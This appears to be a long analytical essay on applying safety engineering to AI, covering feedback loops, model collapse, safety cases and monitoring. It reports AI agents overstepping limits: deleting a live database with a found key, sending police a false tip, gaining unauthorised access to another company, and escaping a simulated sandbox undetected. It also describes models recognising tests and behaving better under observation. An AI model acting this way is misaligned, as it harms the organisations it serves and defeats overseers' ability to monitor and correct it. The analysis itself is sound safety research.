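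| Retraining | Prediction when ε = 0.5 | Prediction when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| First | 15 | 22 |
| Second | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Third | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Later | Approaches 20 | Keeps growing |

With ε = 0.5, each retraining halves the gap between the prediction and the stable point, 20. With ε = 1.2, the equation still has a stable point, at −50, but each retraining moves the prediction further from it. The growth would eventually stop, since a day has only 1,440 minutes, but the viewers would set the limit, not the site.

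A system can converge to a stable point that is bad. If a bank expects an applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely, and the bank's later data support its forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence people, but finds that such predictions are often undesirable.

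### When the model's influence is strong

Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a company can stabilise a strong feedback loop by adding a penalty for large predictions. In the example with ε = 1.2, a penalty of strength 1 halves each new prediction, so the series runs 11, 11.6, 11.96 and approaches 12.5. The predictions become less accurate as a result, because people then watch 25 minutes, twice what the site predicted. Hardt argues that the ranking remains correct even when the predicted numbers are wrong. A site that only has to rank channels will eventually favour the better ones, even though its own promotion affects viewing far more than quality does.

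This reassurance depends on promotion affecting every channel equally. Hardt's equations also cover unequal effects, which can reverse the order. For example, if people would watch one channel for 10 minutes and another for 8 without promotion, and each predicted minute adds 0.2 minutes of viewing to the first and 1.2 to the second, then under the same penalty the predictions settle at about 5.6 and 10 minutes. The worse channel is then ranked higher.

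Hardt's most useful result for safety may be a way to measure the strength of the loop. If nothing else changes, ε is one change in the prediction divided by the change before it. In the table, 2.5 ÷ 5 is 0.5 and 14.4 ÷ 12 is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the predictions will run away, so the site can detect the problem after two retrainings. Outside events distort the estimate. If interest in the first case rose from 10 minutes to 12 before the second retraining, the series would run 10, 15, 19.5, and the ratio would be 0.9 instead of 0.5. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies this mixture of outside drift and the model's own influence, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) addresses how to estimate the sensitivity with proper margins of error.

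A site could separate the two more directly by ignoring its predictions for a random group of viewers. It would have to choose them from everyone it hopes to reach, not only its existing users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the worst case an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

### Prophecies, policies and targets

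Social scientists knew of this problem long before machine learning. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the prediction fails. A traffic forecast can fail this way when drivers crowd onto a road it predicted would be clear.

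Merton's main concern was racism. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, so some broke strikes, and the unionists took this as proof that they had been right. Merton countered that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions admitted Black members. More data collected under the old policy would only have strengthened the unionists' belief.

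Economists asked whether a public forecast could be right. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would invalidate it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a correct forecast exists as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If a pollster forecasts a vote share of 0 per cent, the result can't be lower, and if the forecast is 100 per cent, the result can't be higher. The forecast and the result must therefore be equal at some point in that range. The proof doesn't show that this forecast is easy to find or good for the voters.

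In the 1970s, economists fitted large models to past data and used them to compare policies that governments had not yet tried. Some of these models implied that permanently higher inflation would keep unemployment down. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected that the fitted relationships depend on people's expectations, which change when the policy changes. Under this objection, now called the Lucas critique, a model can forecast next quarter very well and still be useless for choosing a policy. For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the US gold depository, so its records show no benefit from having guards, but someone would soon rob it if the guards were dismissed. Similarly, a company that has had no incidents under close monitoring cannot tell from that record what would happen under less monitoring.

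Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. If Shell had paid bonuses for a low leak rate at Moerdijk, it might have received fewer reports of leaks without having fewer leaks. This can happen whenever people find it easier to change the measure than the thing it stands for, even if their expectations about the economy stay the same.

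Second-order cybernetics, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster championed in the 1970s, includes the observer in the system under study. Ashby's controller stands outside the clock it corrects, but a developer that tests a model, trains the next one on the results and then tests that one helps shape what it measures. Von Foerster's idea is less exact than the others and yields no equation like Perdomo's, but it bears on where to draw the system boundary, because analysts who leave the evaluators outside it will miss the loop between testing and training.

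### Incentives to shift one's own inputs

None of this requires a system to try to change its environment. Krueger and colleagues asked when training would produce a system that does. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. But if a news site scores its software on how well it predicts clicks, the software can raise its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

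The researchers built two small tests. In one, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right answer was always zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. In the other test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. Training rewarded only the current round, so the program was supposed to defect.

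Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When it was added with large populations, the programs often exploited their effect on later rounds. Copies that happened to improve their own future conditions scored better and survived, although the scoring rule had not changed. One common algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes failed even without this selection, and in three of five runs it settled on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

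Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing a story made readers more interested in its topic, and where readers who disliked the top story came back less. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and changed the readers faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The extra change in readers appeared only with programs that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that weak programs can't improve their accuracy by changing their readers.

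As a remedy, the researchers rotated the programs among copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the small tests, except in a few settings where programs still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

These experiments used tiny programs in artificial worlds, and the researchers built the news site so that recommendations would change its readers. The results can't show how often commercial systems change their users, but they show that developers can't predict from the scoring rule alone how a system will raise its score, because that also depends on the training method. A company that tries many versions of a chatbot and keeps the one people return to most often is applying a similar kind of selection. It should check whether that version is more useful or has made its users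 more dependent on it.

### Training on AI-generated data

Language models change their own inputs more directly, because their output ends up on the web and developers train later models on web pages. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) adds that people paid to label training data sometimes have an AI model do the work.

Many researchers fear "model collapse", in which models get worse with each generation trained on earlier models' output. Rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents written by the last one. The fact has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the first set. If it is, no later model can learn it unless someone adds documents from elsewhere.

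How likely collapse is in practice depends partly on how it is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts any case in which a model does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Such a model may still be very good, so this outcome is much milder than a model becoming useless. The same review notes the criticism that many catastrophic scenarios assume models are trained in unrealistic ways.

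Hardt's analysis is more optimistic. If the latest model supplies 90 per cent of each training set and a fixed source of good data supplies the other 10 per cent, the gap between the model and that source shrinks by a tenth each round, so less than a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old data in one growing pool, with the same mix in each new batch, halving the remaining gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have passed.

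But Hardt assumes that every model has unlimited training data and learns it perfectly. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output never changes, so the mathematics leaves out the loss of rare facts that causes collapse. This may be why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that small, fixed shares of human data are not enough to prevent collapse, and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

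A developer that has kept its old data and models can go back to them after a collapse, so *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) goes too far in stating that recovery is nearly impossible. Developers can also choose what they train on. Kolt and colleagues note that synthetic data were central to DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. A developer can run generated programs or check generated proofs and keep only the ones that work, which brings in information from outside the model. Frontier models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, so a general collapse looks unlikely for developers that select their data carefully.

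Errors that are harder to check are a greater concern for safety. Kolt and colleagues give the example of legal software with a slight bias against consumers. The bias could grow if developers train later models on the software's output, even though those models might improve on every standard test of legal ability.

### Agent-written code as the standard

Code can create the same kind of loop without any retraining, which Carlucci and colleagues call codebase saturation. An agent writes a change and an explanation of it, a developer submits both, and reviewers accept them into the company's shared code. The agent then reads that code as context for its next task. Over months, the tests, documentation and examples that reviewers use to tell normal code from suspicious code come to reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent habitually leaves out a certain security check, its tests are likely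 to leave it out too.

Control of the standard can pass from people to agents quickly. Suppose people wrote all of a company's original tests, but the company replaces 5 per cent of its tests each month and agents write 90 per cent of the replacements. After two years, agents will have written about 64 per cent of the tests in use. This can happen without anyone deciding that agents should set the standard, and even if the company uses the same model throughout.

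Carlucci and colleagues couldn't check whether this is happening. A company could check by running new code every month against a set of tests that people wrote and agents can't edit. If new code passes the current tests as often as ever but fails more of the protected ones, either the standard has moved or the protected tests are out of date. Engineers would have to look at the failures to find out which. The protected tests do the same job as Hardt's fixed source of good data, and people need to add to them occasionally because the software changes.

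### Levees and banks

Engineers and regulators are already familiar with systems that change their own environment. Levees, for example, keep rivers off flood plains and so encourage people to build there. Suppose 100 houses stand on land that floods once every ten years, so that floods damage an average of ten houses a year. A levee reduces the floods to one a century, and people build another 1,400 houses behind it. The average rises to 15 houses a year, and a single flood now damages all 1,500. An engineer who assessed the levee using only the original 100 houses would have expected the average to fall to one.

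Flood planners respond by managing land use as well as water. They restrict building, require raised floors, price insurance according to risk and leave room for rivers to spread. The Netherlands sets stricter standards for dykes that protect more people and property. Planners can also forecast how many houses a levee will attract and account for them when deciding whether to build it.

Banks respond to rules faster than households move. International rules agreed in 1988 generally required banks to hold the same capital, 8 per cent, against a loan to a strong company as against one to a weak company. Banks therefore had a reason to sell off their safer loans and keep the riskier, more profitable ones. Financial models can change markets too. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found that a famous formula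 for pricing options "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. (One of the economists behind the formula, Robert C. Merton, is the son of the sociologist who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies.)

Regulators have since combined measures that are hard to satisfy with the same trick. They added a simple limit on total borrowing to the risk-based capital rules, and a bank can't escape that limit by relabelling its assets. Supervisors also run stress tests and change the scenarios so that banks can't prepare for just one. Economists developed new tools in response to Lucas. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes how to simulate a policy in an existing model while letting people's expectations respond to it. These methods have not ended financial crises, but they are better than assuming that banks won't change their behaviour.

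Kolt and colleagues recommend borrowing adaptive management from climate and environmental policy, in which regulators treat each rule as provisional and revise it as results come in. They note that leading frameworks for governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act, allow for revision but don't specify what information should trigger it. They say this isn't necessarily a defect, since no rule can anticipate everything. Leveson, by contrast, advises settling the response in advance.

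AI makes this old problem harder. A town may take decades to grow behind a levee, while agents can rewrite a test suite in months. A levee mainly affects where people live, whereas a general-purpose model can affect what people write, buy, believe and program, and many such models affect one another. Training can also select models for their effects on their environment, which does not happen with levees.

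### What STAMP can absorb

STAMP is a theory of feedback, so it can readily represent these loops. Google's quota adjuster is an example. A quota limits what a service can use, so if the adjuster wrongly reduced it, the next usage reading would be low because of the reduction and would seem to justify it. An analyst who draws an arrow from the quota back to the usage figure can add the constraint that the adjuster must not treat low use as low demand when the service is asking for more than its quota allows.

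Carlucci and colleagues wrote a broader constraint of this type, which requires the company to detect when a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. Leveson's advice to record assumptions and check them also applies directly. For example, a company can record the assumption that people wrote most of the tests and check it every month.

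Management of change needs more adaptation because it normally starts when someone proposes a change, such as a new catalyst, and asks for approval. Reviewers can gradually adopt an agent's habits, and readers' tastes can change, without anyone proposing it. A measurement therefore has to trigger the review, for example when agents have written half of the tests or when results on the protected set fall by five percentage points.

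STPA also doesn't measure how strong a loop is. The video site's diagram would look the same with ε = 0.5 as with ε = 1.2, although the loop settles in the first case and diverges in the second. Control engineers routinely calculate loop strength for machines, and Hardt's ratio is a simple version of that calculation for predictions. Analysts could use STPA to find the loops and then run experiments to measure the ones that matter.

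Those experiments need a comparison that the system hasn't influenced. A video site can withhold its predictions from some viewers, and a software company can lock away some tests. The developer of a widely used chatbot has a harder task. It can deny a new feature to a random 5 per cent of its users, but those users still read web pages the chatbot helped write and work with colleagues who use it. A comparison between the two groups would miss any effect that reaches both.

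## Specifying the boundary and operating conditions of a general-purpose AI

A developer has to decide what counts as part of a system before it can measure how the system affects its users or anyone else. In several dangerous industries, companies must record this decision and others like it in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence". The argument has to show that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment.

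Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil and the railways followed after accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the company, which knows its own plant best, has to show how it meets it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

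### A safety case for a lift

An invented but typical example, a passenger lift in an office block, shows what a company must decide before the argument can begin.

| Decision | The lift |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The car, ropes, brakes, doors, control software and maintenance contract are inside; passengers and the power supply are outside |
| Operating conditions | Indoors, between 5 and 40°C, with a load of up to 630 kg, and not during a fire |
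| Intended use | Carrying people and hand luggage between floors |
| Harm | Death or injury to passengers or maintenance staff |
| Acceptable risk | At most one death in ten billion journeys |

The argument can then be short. The elevator car will not fall, because any one of its steel ropes can hold it and a brake grips the guide rails if the car descends too fast. The evidence is a strength test on the ropes and a trial of the brake with a full load.

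A lift also enforces some of its own operating conditions. If nine heavy people get in, a sensor detects the extra weight and the car stays where it is. If the fire alarm sounds, the car returns to the ground floor and opens its doors.

The acceptable risk per journey depends on how many lifts there are. At one death per billion journeys, a lift that makes 500 journeys a day would kill someone about once in 5,500 years, but a country with 300,000 such lifts would have about 55 deaths a year. The table therefore uses one death per ten billion journeys.

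### The same decisions for an AI agent

One example is an agent that does office work for a company and can browse the web, use email, and write and run programs.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) gives a rule for drawing the system boundary. If the boundary is too small, the safety argument misses risks that the designer is responsible for, and if it is too big, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. The rule works well for a lift, whose parts are bolted to the building, but is harder to apply to an AI agent, because what the agent can affect depends partly on what it finds. In April 2026, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software used for trials. It ran into a problem with its login details, found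 a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. An analyst who drew the boundary around the staging environment would have left out the database, although the agent could reach it.

Control over the agent is also split, because one company trains the model and another gives it access to files and accounts. Lift makers and building owners divide control similarly, but a lift maker can list the owner's duties on a few pages. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that gaps in legal liability for agents remain, especially for model developers.

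The operating conditions are even harder to specify. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* divides them into the things a system may encounter, what it can do on its own, and the scenarios in which it does so. It warns that a complete definition could be intractable for a system in the open world. A self-driving car can at least be limited to conditions such as "dry, mapped roads below 50 km/h", and it can detect rain and pull over. For a general-purpose AI, "office tasks in English" is too broad to be a useful condition, because it covers a lunch order, a legal threat and an email in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that an operating domain depends on people's understanding of which variations matter. People know that rain matters to a camera because they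 know how cameras work, but nobody knows in advance which difference between two emails will change what an agent does. The agent's own work may also change the emails it receives.

The intended use of a general-purpose model is unclear almost by definition. Habli and colleagues describe such a model as one made without explicit consideration of the final system it will be part of. Developers often list what the model must not do instead. In *Safe, as They See It* (2026), Brinsa describes an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 that had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out filling in forms, and when the agent reached a page about an unsolved killing, it used a form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, claiming to have seen someone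 near the scene. A spam filter caught the message.

Safety cases also usually focus on intended use and leave deliberate attacks to security specialists. For a frontier model, this would exclude one of the main worries, that somebody will use it to make a weapon. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international research agenda, treats defining a system's purpose as a research topic in its own right.

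Koopman (2025), an engineer who works on self-driving cars, counts "negative societal externalities" as losses, alongside death, injury and damage to property or the environment. These societal effects hardly matter for lifts, but they matter a great deal for a chatbot that gives medical advice. It is also often unclear what to compare the chatbot with. One wrong answer in a hundred would be alarming from a doctor but might be a large improvement for people who otherwise get no advice. Evidence can show how often each outcome occurs, but people still have to decide which comparison is fair.

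### How sure is sure enough?

Even with an agreed definition of harm, somebody has to set the level of acceptable risk. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and co-authors, proposes that developers split a deployment into subsystems, such as an agent together with the program that monitors its output. Developers then argue that each subsystem has an acceptably low probability of causing an unacceptable outcome on its own, and do the same for interactions between subsystems. This gives the argument a clear structure but doesn't specify what probability is acceptably low.

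It may also be difficult to show that a probability is low, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. Someone may think it 80 per cent likely that a model isn't scheming against its developers and still have no way to become confident of this, even if it is true. If a regulator wanted 99 per cent confidence, a test that every harmless model passes would be enough only if a harmful model had at most a 4 per cent chance of passing it. To show this, developers would need to know how harmful models behave in the test, and a model that recognises the test may behave well on purpose.

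Scale makes this worse, as it does for lifts. If an agent product completes 100 million tasks a day and each task has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a death, there will be one death every ten days on average.

### Does safety engineering need a science of agents?

Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, argues that safety engineering can't replace scientific work on intelligence. Some people expect the methods that safety engineers have refined over decades to be enough for advanced AI, while others think we need to discover deeper truths about intelligence. According to Long, anyone who applies these methods to a highly capable system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems, so it is unclear how to use them on such a system or whether they work.

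He equates these problems with those of agent foundations, a field that studies what an agent is, what it means for one to have goals, and how it can reason about a world that contains it. Much of the classical theory treats the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* discusses what goes wrong when the agent is part of the environment it reasons about. Specifying the system boundary is a problem of this kind when an agent can copy itself to another computer or edit the program that runs it.

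Long's argument holds only if a safety case needs these decisions, nobody can make them for a capable AI without a better understanding of agents, and agent foundations would provide that understanding.

A safety case needs decisions about the system's boundary and operating conditions, but they only have to be precise enough to support its claim. For example, the makers of a lift need to know roughly how much passengers weigh and that some will put a hand between the doors, but they don't need a theory of passenger behaviour.

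The need for a science of agents is more doubtful. An airliner's safety depends on its pilots, who are general-purpose agents with minds that nobody fully understands. Airlines manage without such a science by relying on training, licences, medical checks, a second pilot and decades of records about how crews behave. Long could reply that these records are useful because people change slowly and differ from one another within familiar limits. The record of last year's AI model may be a poor guide to this year's, and a model, unlike a pilot, can run as ten thousand copies. That is a good reply, but it shows only that AI developers lack a substitute for the science, and they might still find one.

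Some of the decisions aren't scientific. A complete theory of agents wouldn't tell a regulator how many deaths to accept, or whether a decline in people's creativity counts as harm. PocketOS could have kept its database out of reach without such a theory, by storing the key elsewhere. But science is needed to determine whether an agent that behaves well in tests will still do so in untested situations where it has more power. Agent foundations may help with this, but so may research on how training shapes behaviour and on what happens inside a model, which is closer to the systems that companies build.

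Long is right about highly capable agents with broad access, because an argument for their safety has to rely on how they choose to behave. He is less convincing about agents that can do little damage however they behave.

### Dobbe's case against safe general-purpose AI

Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology who co-wrote the PHASE guideline, thinks much of the field looks for safety in the wrong place. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI and concludes that no technical choice about the model can safeguard the whole system. One of his examples is software that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust the model until it meets some measure of fairness, but officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and data from those arrests may then train the next model. An analyst would find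 this problem only by including the police in the system boundary.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had just published. He objects that the report defines a system as a model plus components such as filters and a user interface, which leaves out the user. He also argues that it confuses safety with reliability, since an accurate face recognition program can be very dangerous when a government uses it to persecute a minority.

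Dobbe applies Leveson's curse of flexibility, the lack of physical limits on software, to general-purpose AI. Under commercial pressure, developers patch problems with another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design. Leveson found that the worst problems arise when nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it shouldn't. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case because nobody fully understands the models, and because their developers work far from the doctors or engineers who know what a particular job requires. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler, specialised systems would be more logical for many safety-critical jobs.

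Dobbe is right that "this model is safe" is an incomplete claim, because a model's safety depends on its context. Calling a model unsafe also requires knowing its context, yet in 2022 he described large language models as "unsafe by design". Like a model, a steel beam is neither safe nor unsafe until someone builds with it, but the mill can still certify its strength, and every builder relies on the certificate.

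Some measures also work best inside the model. If a model has never learned how to make a dangerous virus more infectious, it can't explain this to anyone, whichever product it is part of. A filter in one company's product has no effect on a stolen copy of the model. The harm still requires a laboratory and a person with bad intentions, as Habli and colleagues say of such cases, but the developer controls neither.

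### Bounding the deployment

Developers can also reply that they don't have to bound the model if they can bound the deployment. Dobbe suggests something close to this when discussing a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. His suggested remedies include using the vision system only where its mistakes can't create a hazard.

The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity's agent that can read donors' records and send emails. The charity instructs it not to disclose confidential information and runs 10,000 tests without a leak. This doesn't show that the agent can't leak. If the tests resemble real use, the charity can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three emails in 10,000 will leak something. At 500 emails a day, that still allows about one leak a week.

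The charity could instead stop the agent from sending emails. The agent would only choose a donor's record, and an ordinary program would fill in a standard receipt and send it to the address in the same record. Whichever record the agent chose, the details would go to the donor they concerned. The charity could argue this without making any claim about the model, much as the lift's makers can ignore how heavy people are because the car won't move if it is overloaded. However, the agent could no longer answer donors' unusual questions.

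For more capable systems, developers can combine limits on the deployment with claims about the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes training an AI system through a debate game. It argues that the system has become good at the game, that this makes it mostly honest, that it will stay mostly honest during use, and that the deployment can tolerate some errors. Being mostly honest may be enough if other researchers will repeat the system's experiments, but not if one false answer could lead to something irreversible.

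Specifying a boundary for an AI system helps only if the system stays within it. In 2026 OpenAI failed to contain its agents even during an evaluation, when they gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, explains that OpenAI had trained the agents to persist and left them considerable freedom in how to do the task, which they used to expand their access. He blames the conditions that OpenAI created more than the agents' autonomy.

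*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* tests any such limit by whether developers can enforce it without assuming what it is supposed to establish. The charity's receipt program passes because it works the same way whatever the model does. Using a second copy of the model to read each email and decide whether it is confidential fails the test, because the charity would have to trust the model's judgement to show that it needn't trust the model.

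Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer looser bounds. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes systems whose effects stay within a limited domain and which people can interrupt before a problem gets out of hand. Its claim that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic aren't interested in this kind of safety is too strong, since all three restrict what some of their products can do, but customers pay them largely for generality. Customers can also set their own limits. Canada's AI safety institute published guidance in late 2026 on keeping agents to their intended tasks. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes this guidance as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk.

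### The Nimrod and the search for proof

A company can fill in every part of a safety case and still miss serious dangers. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe and had left many other hazards unresolved. They had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

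In a 2011 paper on safety cases, Leveson drew a broader warning from the crash. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as a hazard analysis such as STPA does.

AI developers can easily make this mistake because they choose their own tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one version of a test. An honest team that blames the failures on badly designed tests and tries 20 independent versions has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that the model passes. Reporting all 20 results would reveal the problem, as would paying a separate team to make the model fail.

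### Repairs from established industries

Feakins and colleagues call documents that rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety", and they think safety cases for frontier AI could become documents of this kind. AI developers justify using safety cases by pointing to other industries that use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification no longer applies if the developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

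The most important omission is the system's full life cycle. Established industries start a safety case when design begins and maintain it until they scrap the system. Most work on frontier AI concerns the decision to release a finished model, and bases the claim that the model is safe on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of the many decisions engineers made during its development, and bird-strike testing is only one of the checks. A full safety case for an AI model would cover decisions such as what to leave out of the training data and whether a planned design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

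Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two. Similarly, a strength test on a rope doesn't show that a lift is safe without an explanation of how the ropes hold the car. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture suit only less capable systems, because they think more capable and opaque systems need a safe organisation even more.

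These criticisms are mostly fair, but the comparison with engines overstates how well AI is understood. Engineers know how a thicker blade will change an engine's strength, whereas AI developers know much less about how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for AI, and the safety argument has to rely more on the final tests. The evidence from established industries is also less solid than the criticism implies. Habli and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the criticism, acknowledge that critics such as Leveson have found little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

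Their own proposal, the BIG argument, is a plan for a whole safety case. The letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against values such as fairness and privacy, an integrated one connects the technical claims with the social ones, and a grounded one ties both to established practice, such as deriving requirements from hazards. The plan has four connected parts:

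- An ethical argument explains which trade-offs the developers made and why the people affected should accept them.
- A system argument covers the hazards of the whole deployment, including monitoring and human oversight.
- An argument about any model trained for one purpose justifies its data and its performance.
- An argument about any general-purpose model covers its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

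One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know it is dangerous to give a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high. This is listed as a hazard in the system argument, and the developers translate it into a penalty during training. If doctors later find another dangerous combination, the connections between hazards and penalties show which part of the training to change.

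This addresses Dobbe's complaint that technical and social work proceed separately, and it gives model developers and their customers a way to fit their arguments together, but the conditions are still difficult to specify. Habli and colleagues base the system argument on York's own guidance for autonomous systems, *SACE*, whose first stage is to define and validate the operating context. A hospital that adopts a general-purpose agent for sepsis can do that because it knows its wards, its patients and who will read the recommendations. A developer that releases the same model to the public can complete the argument about the model's capabilities but would have to guess at most of the system argument.

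## Strategic AI behaviour and unrecoverable accidents

A developer that guesses wrongly how the public will use its model can watch what people do and correct the guess. Critics who doubt that safety engineering will work for advanced AI think this kind of correction may fail, because a capable model may behave differently when people are watching and lead them to the wrong conclusions, and because the first serious accident may leave nobody able to learn from it.

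### Feedback from a model that can recognise a test

The argument from strategic behaviour begins with STAMP's own account of control:

1. A controller chooses its commands using its process model, so it can keep a process within limits only if that model is roughly right.
2. The process model stays right only if the feedback is accurate.
3. A capable AI system can often tell when people are testing or monitoring it, and it may behave better then than at other times.
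4. If it does, the feedback describes its behaviour under observation and not its behaviour in general.
5. People who rely on this feedback will think the system is within its limits when it isn't, and so won't intervene.

The first two premises come directly from Leveson. The dispute is over whether the third is true and how much goes wrong if it is.

A machine can behave differently during a test without any intent of its own to deceive. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars passed for years, until researchers from West Virginia exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road.

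Evidence for the third premise has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI also says its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent details in a simulated tool or file can be enough to reveal a test.

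Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 100 but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects 96 per cent of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only one test in 2,500. Running more tests would only make this wrong figure more precise, because the error comes from the model's ability to tell tests from real tasks. If it also suspected a test in 96 per cent of real tasks, it would misbehave just as rarely there, and the test result would be accurate. A developer therefore needs to measure how often the model suspects a test in real tasks as well as in tests.

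Developers can also check how a model behaves in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars on the road. This works for common faults but not for the behaviour that worries the critics most, because nobody can responsibly give a model a real opportunity to do enormous harm to see whether it does.

Monitoring a model while it works is another source of feedback. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, but without writing any, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about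 six minutes. AISI also had models try to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 got out undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

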